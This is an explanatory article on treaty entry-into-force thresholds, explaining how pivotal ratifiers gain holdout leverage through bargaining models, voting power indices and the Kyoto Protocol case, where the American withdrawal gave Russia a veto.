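# Pivotal ratifiers and holdout leverage under treaty entry-into-force thresholds

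## What entry-into-force thresholds are and when one ratifier becomes decisive

After many countries agree on a treaty's text, the treaty usually takes effect only once enough of them, or enough of a specified group, have formally consented to be bound. The treaty's entry-into-force threshold, which economists call a minimum participation rule, sets how many and which countries must consent. The 2003 convention on tobacco control, for example, needed forty consents.

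A threshold protects willing states from taking on a burden alone. But if the others cannot meet the threshold without one country, that country may be able to delay the treaty, obtain better terms or block it. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied this leverage through models, laboratory experiments and the histories of particular treaties, including those on climate change and nuclear testing.

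### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how a treaty becomes binding. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference requires two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments then sign, but for most multilateral treaties a state is not bound until it also ratifies, by depositing a formal document of consent with the treaty's depositary (often the Secretary-General of the United Nations), who counts the ratifications. According to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), this two-step procedure dates from a time of slow communications, when governments wanted to be sure that an envoy had not exceeded instructions. Many governments now use the interval to pass legislation and meet constitutional requirements,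 so a parliament can still block a treaty that its government has signed. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, and its accession normally counts towards the threshold like a ratification.

A state can ratify a treaty before it enters into force, so the Vienna Convention distinguishes a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound, from a "party", for which the treaty is in force. In the meantime, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, but only as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Negotiators can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait. Once ratifications reach the threshold, there is usually a further wait, ranging from thirty days to twelve months according to the United Nations handbook on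 final clauses (2003). The treaty then binds only the states that have ratified it.

If a treaty sets no threshold and the negotiators agree on none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires all the negotiating states to consent before the treaty enters into force, which gives each of them a veto. According to the United Nations handbook, this default rule has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Any threshold short of unanimity gives an individual holdout, a party that withholds consent others need, less leverage than the default does. How much less depends on how the threshold is drafted.

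### Four kinds of threshold

A head count requires ratification by a set number of states, which can be any states. The 1956 supplementary convention on slavery required two, and the statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty. A weighted share requires ratification by states that together make up a given part of some total. The Food Aid Convention of 1999, for example, required governments responsible for 75 per cent of the promised aid. A named-state requirement prevents a treaty from entering into force until every state on a list has ratified it, as with the 44 states in an annex to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A combination joins two or more such conditions.

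Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement under which industrialized countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, combines a threshold for the number of ratifiers with one for their share of emissions. The Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of the industrialized group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A ratification by a regional organization, such as the European Community, did not add to the count of its member states. The article fixed the emission figures at those the countries had officially reported by the date of adoption, so anyone could work out in advance which countries could block entry into force.

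Other clauses have been harder for the depositary to apply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, required ratification by states responsible for two thirds of the estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986, but did not define the estimate. The Secretary-General announced the protocol's entry into force only after information from the parties confirmed that the ratifications were sufficient.

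A treaty that requires both a number of countries and a share of some total can also meet the first condition before the second. After a round of ratifications in November 2015, IMO reported in *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* that 47 countries had joined its convention on ships' ballast water, which needed 30. Their fleets made up at most 34.56 per cent of world tonnage, and the convention needed 35. The Kyoto Protocol was in a similar position by March 2003, when 105 countries had ratified it but accounted for only 43.9 per cent of the relevant emissions, according to the *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003). In both cases enough countries had joined, so further ratifications mattered only for the share they added.

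### Why negotiators want them

The most obvious reason for a government to make its obligations depend on those of others is that it fears acting alone. Where a treaty produces something that everyone enjoys, such as a stable climate, a state does best by staying out while others bear the burden, which economists call free riding. In a student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) argues that states set demanding thresholds to protect themselves against this. She adds that a threshold set too high may keep the treaty from ever taking effect, while one set too low makes it look ineffective.

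Competition between industries is another motive, as the last days of the Montreal talks showed. The draft would have let the ozone treaty start once the United States and any one other large producer of chlorofluorocarbons had ratified. The American delegation proposed a much stricter rule, under which any country with at least 10 per cent of world production could hold the treaty up, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. US officials said they did not want American firms to be at a disadvantage against competitors in countries outside the pact. One official thought the veto more symbolic than real, since Washington expected all the major countries to agree. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the proposal gave America's trade rivals a veto over environmental policy. The two disagreed about how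 the other producers would behave. The final text, with its two-thirds share, was looser than the American proposal.

Some agreements do not work below a certain size. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* (2025), a background paper by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, sets out two conditions for a planned centre that would help states with investment disputes. The centre would need a minimum number of members, preferably at least twenty, and contributions large enough to cover a notional annual budget of $4.5 million. Some negotiators had suggested a separate quota for the countries the centre is meant to serve. UNCITRAL cautioned that this might delay the opening, since such countries may hesitate to join before the services exist.

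The United Nations handbook describes the same trade-off in general terms. Requiring particular categories of state to ratify brings in those with a large interest in the subject, the main funders, or those crucial to carrying out the treaty, but it normally delays entry into force.

### How a state becomes pivotal

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have weights of 50, 30 and 20, and a treaty needs ratifiers with a combined weight of at least 60 to enter into force. The slack, meaning the most weight that can stay out while the rest can still reach the threshold, is 40. A's weight exceeds the slack, so A can block the treaty alone. Neither B nor C can block it alone, but they can together, because A has only 50 and needs one of them to reach the threshold.

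A pivotal ratifier is a state whose ratification decides whether the treaty reaches its threshold, given what the other states have done or will do. Because a state's pivotal status depends on the others' actions, an announcement by one state changes the position of the rest.

| Announcement | Weight still available | Slack left | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | A |
| B will stay out | 70 | 10 | A and C |
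| C will stay out | 80 | 20 | A and B |
| A will stay out | 50 | None (10 short) | A has already blocked |

A state can block entry into force alone whenever its weight exceeds the remaining slack. When B withdraws, the slack falls from 40 to 10, and C, the smallest of the three, gains a veto even though its weight and its interest in the treaty have not changed.

At Kyoto, Japan and Canada asked for an emissions threshold of 75 per cent, which would have given the United States a veto. The chairman of the talks, Raúl Estrada of Argentina, insisted on a footnote to inform ministers that the figure would let one party block entry into force. Estrada settled on 55 per cent, which meant the protocol could enter into force if any single party stayed out, but not if the United States and either the European Union or Russia both did.

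A veto gives a party leverage when the others would rather make it a side payment (money or another benefit given in return for joining) than lose the treaty. Suppose A gains 12 from having the treaty in force and C loses 4. While B is still a possible partner, A can bargain with both B and C, and neither can demand much more than the other would accept. Once B is no longer available, any side payment to C between 4 and 12 leaves both A and C better off than no treaty. The threshold leaves A with no alternative to C, but where in that range they settle depends on their patience, what each knows about the other and how believable their threats are.

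### Pivotal under the clause, indispensable to the purpose

A state is materially indispensable if the agreement would not achieve its purpose without it, whatever the entry-into-force clause provides. This differs from being pivotal, though people often confuse the two, and in some treaties the same state is both. One example is the draft convention on taxing very large multinational companies that came out of talks led by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its main aim, according to the OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges of globalisation* (2023), is to shift some taxing rights to the countries where the companies have their markets. The threshold is 600 points out of about 1,000, and each country's points depend on how many of the affected groups have their parent companies there. The United States holds 486, according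 to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*, and all the other countries together fall short of 600, so the convention cannot enter into force without it. The convention would also achieve little without the United States, because nearly half of the affected groups are based there, so the threshold roughly matches what the purpose requires.

The Kyoto Protocol shows that the state whose ratification brings a treaty into force need not be the one that matters most to its purpose. The United States was the largest emitter in the industrialized group whose emissions the Protocol aimed to limit. The United Nations treaty record lists an American signature on 12 November 1998 but no ratification. Article 25 allowed the Protocol to enter into force without the United States, and it did so on 16 February 2005, ninety days after Russia ratified. It now has 192 parties.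 The American failure to ratify made Russia pivotal, much as B's withdrawal made C pivotal, but Russia's participation did not replace American limits on emissions.

Conversely, a country can complete a threshold without being essential to the treaty's purpose. When the ballast water convention was less than half a percentage point short of its required tonnage, a country with a very modest fleet could have closed the gap. But it would have had little bargaining power as long as several others could have done the same.

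Governments can work out whether a state is pivotal by counting, at least where the weights are clear, but they can disagree in good faith about whether it is indispensable, because that is a judgement about what the treaty is for and how much of it would survive without that state. Lowering a threshold removes a state's power over the treaty's entry into force, but not any power it has because the others need it to change its conduct.

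### Holdouts that want a price and holdouts that want no treaty

In the example, C lost 4 from the treaty and A gained 12, so a bargain was available. If C loses 20 instead, A would not willingly pay enough to bring it in. C may then be using the threshold to stop an agreement it dislikes, and offering better terms will only waste time. C might also gain from the treaty and be willing to ratify without payment, but feign reluctance in the hope of getting one. While C holds out, the three cases look the same from outside because in each a decisive state has not ratified.

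The tax convention illustrates the difficulty. A presidential memorandum ended American participation on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A* (2025). A government that leaves shows little sign of bargaining for better terms, although leaving can also be a bargaining move. The threshold was not the only obstacle either. A week before the memorandum, the co-chairs of the talks had described unresolved issues in the text, according to EY's *Pillar One Update from Co-chairs of Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025).

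Delay by a decisive state therefore proves little about leverage, since a slow parliament can also cause delay. Even a concession is weak evidence of leverage if the state would have received it anyway, or received it while the treaty could still have entered into force without its ratification. When does a threshold give leverage, to whom, and how much?

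## Bargaining theory: how a threshold curbs free riding and rewards refusal

Economists usually study these questions with small models of identical states. Suppose five states must each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a state 3 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each state is therefore better off by 2 if it does not cut, whatever the others do. If every state reasons this way, none cuts and each gets 0, even though each would gain 2 if all five cut.

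Suppose a treaty has no threshold and obliges every state that ratifies it to cut. Once four states have ratified, the fifth gets 2 if it joins and 4 if it stays out, so it stays out. With a threshold of five, the other four would not cut if it refused, so joining is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0. The other four face the same choice, because all five states are pivotal.

A threshold matters more in a larger group. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of economic models of climate agreements, describes a common model in which each further cut costs more than the last and members choose the cuts that maximize their joint gain. Without a threshold, at most three states will stay in such an agreement, however many there are in the world and whatever the costs and benefits. A member that leaves a group of three saves exactly as much as it loses when the other two reduce their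 cuts. In a group of ten, the leaver saves 40.5 in the model's units and loses 9, because the other nine cut only slightly less. Harstad does not consider thresholds, but his formulas imply that if the treaty needed all ten members, the leaver would lose 81, the full benefit of the other nine's cuts.

### When governments are unsure of one another

Requiring every state to ratify is risky if some may turn out to oppose the treaty. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, modelled this risk for a climate treaty. They assumed that each government knows its own benefit from the treaty but not the others', and that all decide at the same time. A government ratifies if its benefit exceeds some critical level. A higher threshold makes each ratification more likely to matter, but also makes failure more likely. In their simulations, the best threshold, as a share of all countries,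 changed little with the number of countries or the cost of acting. It did change with how benefits vary among countries, according to Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*. Black and colleagues also found that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects, contrary to the usual view that big groups cooperate badly.

Kohnz simplified the problem to two types of state, and the five-state example fits her formulas. Suppose each state has a 60 per cent chance of being willing to ratify, at a cost of 3, and otherwise has a cost so high that it will never ratify. A threshold of five succeeds only if all five states are willing, and the probability of that is about 8 per cent. A threshold of four raises the probability of success to 34 per cent, provided that willing states still ratify, but they have some reason not to. A willing state gains 1 by ratifying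 if exactly three others do, but loses 2 if all four others do, because it adds a cut that the treaty did not need.

When the chance that each other state is willing is 60 per cent, the possible gain outweighs the possible loss. Above two thirds it no longer does, and some willing states don't ratify under a threshold of four. Kohnz shows that the best threshold in such cases is the lowest one at which willing states still ratify. It rises as states become more confident that others are willing, because that confidence makes free riding more tempting. If even the more reluctant states would gain from full participation, it is best to require every state to ratify.

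Governments seldom all decide at once, and the order matters. If the five states decide one after another, with a threshold of four, the first is better off refusing even if it is willing to ratify, because its refusal makes the other four pivotal. The treaty then succeeds only if all four are willing, so its chance of success falls from 34 to 13 per cent.

### Going ahead without the holdout

A threshold of five deters refusal because if one state refuses, nobody cuts. But if the fifth state refused, the other four could write a new treaty among themselves, under which each would gain 1. If the fifth expects this, it refuses, because it would gain 4 by refusing and 2 by ratifying.

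In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) built his account of treaties around this difficulty. He calls an agreement self-enforcing only if no state gains by leaving on its own and the states that are supposed to punish a leaver do not prefer, as a group, to let the matter drop. He argues that governments cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate, because they can always talk again. In his model, full cooperation meets both conditions only if the number of states is no greater than one plus the cost of a cut divided by its value to each state that cuts. With a cost of 3 and a value of 1, the limit is four. If one of four states refuses, each of the other three would get 3 from the three remaining cuts and spend 3 on its own, so they gain nothing by continuing and can believably let the treaty fail. If one of five refuses, the remaining four would rather continue.

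If the cost rises to 4.5, the four would lose 0.5 each by continuing without the fifth. They would stop, so the threshold of five becomes believable, but the treaty's value to each state falls from 2 to 0.5. Barrett concludes that sovereign states can sustain full cooperation in large numbers only when there is little to gain from it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he was already pessimistic about what such agreements could achieve.

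Barrett adds that most treaties end up with more parties than their thresholds require. In the five-state example, a state that joins after the threshold has been reached loses 2. Treaties that attract many extra members must therefore offer them something the model leaves out, or require little of them. He suspects that in most treaties the threshold serves more to coordinate states that are ready to act than to deter free riders.

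The four might not go ahead immediately. Suppose the gains recur every year and the four expect the fifth to give in after one year if they wait. By waiting, each loses 1 in the first year and gains an extra 1 every year after that, so patient governments would wait. Harstad describes models in which a coalition missing a member signs only a short agreement, hoping for a larger one later. States invest less in clean technology before a renegotiation, so the short agreement is also worse for the absent state. As a result, large coalitions can hold together.

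Other models in his survey assume that a state considering departure expects further departures to follow. With the quadratic costs described above, coalitions of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 states are then stable. A member of the group of five stays because it expects its exit to leave three members, not four. Kohnz similarly defends thresholds that require every state to ratify, arguing that the groups that survive a refusal in these models tend to be so small that assuming complete collapse is nearly right. This argument does not help in the five-state example, where four states can hold together. It is stronger with a hundred states and the same costs, because states would still gain by leaving until only four remained.

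How well a threshold deters free riding thus depends more on what governments expect the others to do after a refusal than on the clause itself.

### Who chooses the threshold

In the models so far, the threshold is either given or set at the level that is best for the group. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) let the states choose it. In their game, the states first set the minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally all of them choose their policies. Each state reasons backwards from what the others would do under a given threshold.

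Carraro and colleagues wanted to explain why states that do not intend to sign nevertheless accept a threshold. In the five-state example, a threshold of four gives 1 to each of the four members and 4 to the state outside. The outsider has good reason to support the threshold, because it keeps the four from free riding on one another and so secures the cuts the outsider will enjoy. Carraro and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the threshold binds and only some of the states join. A state that thought itself as likely as any other to end up outside would expect 1.6 on average from a threshold of four, so it would prefer the certain 2 from a threshold of five. A state confident of being the outsider would prefer a threshold of four.

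In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014) drop the assumption that states are alike. They find that requiring every state to participate would be efficient, but that states may settle on a rule that allows at least one free rider if a country can exploit bargaining power while they negotiate the rule. In the example, a fifth state that got the threshold lowered from five to four would raise its own gain from 2 to 4, but each of the others would gain 1 less and the total would fall from 10 to 8. Holdout leverage can therefore shape a treaty before anyone ratifies it, and a state that never threatened to block ratification may already have been rewarded during drafting.

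A survey of delegates to climate negotiations offers some support. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high membership requirements, as one would expect of states that do not hope to be the exception. However, the survey recorded what delegates said they wanted, not what they negotiated.

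Negotiators can also err in the other direction, by insisting that everyone move together. In *Flexible Integration?*, Harstad (2006) found that clubs such as the European Union do this too often instead of letting some members cooperate more closely without the rest. Letting each member decide invites free riding, but it is the better rule when members differ greatly and the effects on outsiders are small.

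### What the last state can charge

Suppose now that states can pay each other, and that four states ratify and then bargain as a group with the fifth. Economists often assume that two equally matched bargainers each receive what they would get if the talks failed, plus half of their joint gain from agreeing.

If the treaty fails without the fifth state, that state and the other four as a group each get 0 when they don't reach a deal. Full participation is worth 10 in total, so an equal split gives each side 5. The fifth state gets 2 from the treaty itself and needs a side payment of 3 to reach 5. If the four would go ahead alone, the fifth state gets 4 from free riding and the four get 4 between them, for a total of 8. Full participation adds only 2 to that total. The fifth state receives half of the gain, which brings it to 5, so the side payment is again 3.

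A state has veto leverage when the others lose the treaty if it refuses, and free-rider leverage when the treaty works without it and it does well outside. The two are worth the same here only because a cut happens to cost 3.

| Cost of a cut | Payment if the treaty fails without the fifth state | Payment if the four go ahead alone | Least the fifth state would accept if the four go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
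| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

When cuts cost little, the treaty is worth a great deal, and a state that can veto it can demand a lot for ratifying. As cuts become more expensive, the treaty offers less to share, while the fifth state saves more by staying out. Lowering the threshold from five to four removes the fifth state's veto but also raises what it can expect to gain from free riding, so the other four may have to offer it less, the same or more to join. The lower threshold also helps the four by leaving them with a treaty of some value if the talks break down.

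These figures assume that the treaty already binds the other four states, since at a cost of 2 one of them would itself gain by leaving. The fifth state gains from its veto only because it faces the others as a bloc after they have committed themselves. If all five bargained individually and split the gain equally, each would get 2 and the veto would add nothing, whereas free-rider leverage would still yield 2.4.

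Kohnz cites Denmark as a state that tried to profit from deciding late. The European Union wanted all its members to ratify the Kyoto Protocol before the 2002 Johannesburg summit, and Denmark threatened not to do so unless the Union lowered Denmark's share of the joint emissions reduction.

The others can also lower the payment by penalizing a country that stays out. The Montreal Protocol provides for trade restrictions against countries that do not join, and Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits them with deterring non-participation. In the example, a penalty of 2 on the free rider lowers its payment from 3 to 2. If imposing the penalty also leaves the four worse off by 2 in total, the payment goes back up to 3. For the same reason, Barrett warns that a sanction is hard to believe when it hurts those who impose it. He argues that the ozone sanctions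 were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

### Whether a state can credibly refuse

The table does not show that a state with a veto may be unable to extract payment for it. Suppose the four offer nothing and wait. The fifth state gains 2 if it ratifies and 0 if it refuses. Kohnz proves that a last, pivotal state in this position is certain to ratify, and if everyone knows that, nobody needs to pay it. The proof assumes that states care only about their own gains, which players in laboratory experiments do not always do. A free rider can credibly refuse, because when the four go ahead without it, it is better off outside by 2 and will not join for less.

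A veto becomes more valuable when the others are unsure what its holder wants. The fifth state might, for example, be a sceptic that values each cut at only 0.4. Five cuts would then be worth 2 to it at a cost of 3, so it would lose 1 by ratifying and would refuse. The four stand to gain 8 between them. If they can make one final offer, they can either offer nothing, and lose the whole gain if the state is a sceptic, or pay 1 and be sure of the treaty. Paying is better if they think the chance that the state is a sceptic is more than one in eight. A state that would have ratified for nothing then collects the payment too. Kohnz mentions the incentive to feign reluctance as a drawback of side payments, which she leaves out of her model.

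The four can use delay to find out whether a state is bluffing. Suppose they offer nothing at first and a payment of 2 later. Before any loss from delay, a keen state gets 2 by ratifying at once or 4 by waiting, while a sceptic loses 1 by ratifying at once or gains 1 by waiting. If waiting destroys less than half the value of the bargain, both kinds of state wait and the four learn nothing. If it destroys more than half, the keen state ratifies immediately, so a state that is still outside when the payment comes has shown that it would lose by ratifying without one. Everyone goes without the treaty in the meantime, which is one reason why, as Harstad notes, models of bargaining under incomplete information typically predict delay or some other waste.

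A short delay is therefore poor evidence that a state requires large concessions to ratify. A long delay is better evidence, but a state that wants no treaty on any terms can also wait indefinitely without losing anything.

### Several holdouts at once

With a threshold of five, a lone holdout that receives 3 leaves the other four states with 5 to share. Two holdouts that each insist on 3 take the entire gain of the three states that have ratified. Three holdouts would demand 9 from two states that gain only 4 between them, and the treaty would fail even though every state prefers it to no treaty. Any of the three could have won its demand as the only holdout. Buyers who need every plot of land on a site, and debtors who need every creditor's consent, face the same problem.

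Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) studied bargainers who can publicly commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen minimum, though a commitment holds only with some probability. Under a unanimity rule, a wasteful outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if there are few enough players and commitments are likely enough to hold, perhaps because players are more careful about what they demand when they know the others may be unable to back down. Under any rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient, since the others can reach a deal without a player who asks too much.

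That result does not fully apply to treaties, because a legislature binds the members it outvotes, while a treaty does not bind a state that has refused to ratify it. With a threshold of four and three states already in, the two outsiders are substitutes, so neither can demand much for joining. But each would prefer that the other join, because the joiner gets 1 and the state left outside gets 4. If both wait, both get 0. Barrett likens this to the game of chicken. Holdouts endanger a treaty with a threshold of five by demanding too much in total, while under a lower threshold they can endanger it by each waiting for another state to provide the last ratification.

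States that expect such demands may also change their behaviour years earlier. Harstad observes in *Majority Rules and Incentives* that the larger the majority a club requires, the more the winners from a decision must compensate the losers, and that members then invest too little in becoming winners. In climate talks, a country that has already built up its renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others can press it to accept a tighter limit than they would ask of a country without any.

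## Measuring each state's decisiveness with voting power indices

The bargaining models mostly assume identical states, but many thresholds give states different weights. A state's weight is a poor guide to how often its ratification will decide the outcome. Le Tensorer and Merlin illustrate this in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC* with three shareholders who decide by majority. If they hold 51, 1 and 48 per cent of the shares, the first decides everything and the other two have no power. If they hold 49, 2 and 49 per cent, any two of them form a majority, so each has a third of the power.

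### How the indices work

Voting power indices count the combinations of ratifiers, or coalitions, in which a state is critical, meaning that the coalition reaches the threshold with that state but would fall short without it. In the earlier example, states A, B and C have weights of 50, 30 and 20, and the threshold is 60. Each state either ratifies or does not, so there are eight possible coalitions. Three of them reach the threshold: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical in all three, B only in the first and C only in the second.

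In the formulas below, n is the number of states, c is the number of coalitions in which the state is critical, and W is the number of coalitions that reach the threshold.

| Measure | Formula | A | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf index | c ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Normalized Banzhaf index | c ÷ the sum of all states' c | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | c ÷ W | 1 | 1/3 |
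| Coleman's power to initiate action | c ÷ (2ⁿ − W) | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | The sum of (s − 1)! (n − s)! ÷ n! over the coalitions in which the state is critical, where s is the coalition's size | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a state's decision settles the outcome if every other state is as likely to ratify as not. C's decision matters only if A ratifies and B does not, which happens in one case in four. The normalized index rescales these probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. According to *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2000), Lionel Penrose invented the measure in 1946, and others, including John Banzhaf in 1965, later reinvented it independently.

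James Coleman distinguished two kinds of power in 1971. The power to prevent action is the share of successful coalitions that would fail if the state left. It equals 1 when the state has a veto, as A does. The power to initiate action is the share of failing coalitions that would succeed if the state joined. As *Voting in the European Union* points out, both are proportional to the Banzhaf index, so under any one rule all three measures rank states in the same order. But if the rule changes or a state withdraws, the two kinds of power can move in opposite directions.

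The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, is the probability that a given state's ratification is the one that meets the threshold when states ratify one after another and every order is equally likely, as *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) explains. A's ratification meets the threshold in four of the six possible orders.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can give very different results. The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to pass a resolution, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. A treaty with the same structure would require five named states and any four of ten others. One of the ten is critical only when all five named states and exactly three of the other nine have ratified. This can happen in 84 ways, as *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) calculates for the Council. A named state is critical in 848 coalitions, so under the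 Banzhaf index it is about ten times as powerful as one of the ten. Under the Shapley–Shubik index it is about 105 times as powerful, because when states join in a random order, the last of the five named states usually joins after at least four of the ten others.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. The Banzhaf index is closer to the question of whether a treaty enters into force, since entry into force affects every state, whether or not it ratified. A side payment to a holdout looks more like a share of a prize, but neither index includes the costs and benefits that determine the payment's size in the bargaining models.

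The Banzhaf index also has a practical advantage where a few members are very large. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence in bodies with a few large shareholders and many small ones. Industrialized countries' emissions in the Kyoto Protocol are distributed in much the same way.

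### Kyoto before the American withdrawal

Le Tensorer and Merlin report Banzhaf indices for the Kyoto Protocol's emissions threshold. They leave out the separate requirement that 55 countries ratify, because developing countries, which faced no emission limits, quickly helped meet it.

The United States had 50.84 per cent of the voting power with 35.02 per cent of the emissions, and was the only country whose share of power exceeded its share of emissions. Russia had 9.24 per cent of the power with 16.62 per cent of the emissions, and Japan had 6.51 per cent with 7.84 per cent. Power was about a sixth below emission share for Japan and most of the other countries, but more than two fifths below for Russia.

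Le Tensorer and Merlin's emission shares differ somewhat from those that legally counted. They include Ukraine, which is not in the official table from UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, and their figures for the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Switzerland are about a tenth of the official ones. In the official table, the United States has 36.1 per cent, the European Union's fifteen members at the time 24.2, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Canada 3.3 and Australia 2.1. The differences hardly affect the result, since with the official shares the United States still has a little over half the power and Russia about 9 per cent.

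The official shares also show why the American figure is so high. The other countries have 63.9 percentage points between them, and need to supply 18.9 of those if the United States ratifies or 55 if it does not. When each of them is as likely to ratify as not, they supply about 32 on average, which is enough with the United States but not without it. The American decision therefore settles the outcome about 85 per cent of the time.

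Russia's decision matters much less often. If the United States has ratified, the remaining countries, with 46.5 points between them, need 18.9 without Russia or 1.5 with it. When each decides at random, they supply about 23 on average, so they usually reach the threshold without Russia. If the United States has not ratified, they need 37.6 points even with Russia's help, and they supply that many less than 2 per cent of the time. The index therefore gives almost no weight to the situation that arose, in which the United States stayed out and nearly everyone else joined.

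The results also depend on whether the European Union's fifteen members are treated as separate players or as one. Treating them as one is more realistic, because they negotiated together and ratified on the same day. Le Tensorer and Merlin report that this lowers the American share of power from 50.84 to 41.44 per cent. With the official shares, the American figure is about 37 per cent, and Russia's rises from 9 to about 18. Russia's share rises because it can more often fill the gap when the Union's 24.2 points arrive or fail to arrive all at once.

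### What one withdrawal did

In March 2001 the American government withdrew its support for the Protocol. The official emissions shares show how the withdrawal changed the slack (the share that can stay out) and the position of the other states.

| Countries staying out | Share still available | Slack | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45 | Nobody |
| United States | 63.9 | 8.9 | Russia, and the European Union if it acts together |
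| United States and Australia | 61.8 | 6.8 | Russia, Japan, and the European Union if it acts together (or Germany if it acts separately) |

At first no state had a veto, although the United States and Japan together were only about a third of a percentage point short of one. The American withdrawal used up four fifths of the share that could stay out without blocking entry into force. Russia's 17.4 per cent was almost twice what remained, so Russia now had a veto.

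Japan also nearly had a veto. Its share before rounding is 8.55 per cent, against slack of 8.89, so it could block with Canada or Australia, or even with a country as small as Slovakia. Böhringer and Vogt, in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, observe that the Protocol could no longer enter into force without Russia, or without the group of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, and that these countries used their "veto bargaining power" to obtain concessions from the European Union. The group's veto depended on Japan, because the other three had only 5.6 per cent between them.

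The power indices support a similar conclusion. In *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?*, Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin (2005) find that Japan and Russia gained power from the American withdrawal, and that the European Union had counterbalanced the United States by acting as a bloc. The next table shows approximate results for the official shares, with the Union as one player.

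| | Banzhaf index before (%) | Banzhaf index after (%) | Power to prevent before | Power to prevent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | – | 0.8 | – |
| European Union | 19 | 25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Russia | 18 | 25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Japan | 6 | 25 | 0.1 | Just under 1 |

Japan's measured power rose the most, because many states could previously have taken its place in a coalition and now almost none could. Russia's Banzhaf index rose by only about a third, although Russia had acquired a veto. The power to prevent action reflects the veto much better. Russia's power to initiate action fell from about 0.29 to 0.11, because without the United States most coalitions would fail whether Russia joined or not.

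How long a country keeps such a position depends on what it and the others do. Japan gave up its blocking power by ratifying in June 2002. UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) lists the eventual ratifiers at 61.6 per cent of the emissions, including Russia's 17.4 per cent. Without Russia, they would have accounted for 44.2 per cent. According to Grubb's *The Kyoto Protocol*, the United States and Australia were the only rich countries that opposed the Protocol, and Australia's 2.1 per cent could not have filled the gap. The United States could have ended Russia's veto at any time by ratifying, but it did not. Russia kept its veto until it ratified in November 2004, and settled a trade deal with the European Union in the meantime.

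### Raising the threshold and naming states

Le Tensorer and Merlin also ask how power would be distributed if a later climate treaty used a similar threshold but counted the emissions of every party to the climate convention, including developing countries. More than 180 parties could form too many coalitions to count one by one, so they use an approximation. Based on 1995 emissions data, the United States has a weight of 19.22 per cent, China 14.04 and Russia 6.45.

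| Threshold (%) | US index (%) | China's index (%) | Russia's index (%) | US power to prevent | China's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 22.68 | 13.68 | 6.14 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 22.26 | 17.66 | 5.40 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 65 | 17.34 | 16.36 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At a 55 per cent threshold, the American index is less than half its Kyoto value, mainly because China and other developing countries now count towards the threshold. Le Tensorer and Merlin conclude that a higher threshold would spread power more equally. The trend is uneven, since China's index rises and Russia's falls between 55 and 60 per cent. But the indices become more equal because more countries become hard to do without, which makes the treaty harder to bring into force. Le Tensorer and Merlin therefore warn against raising the threshold so far that the largest emitters can block the treaty.

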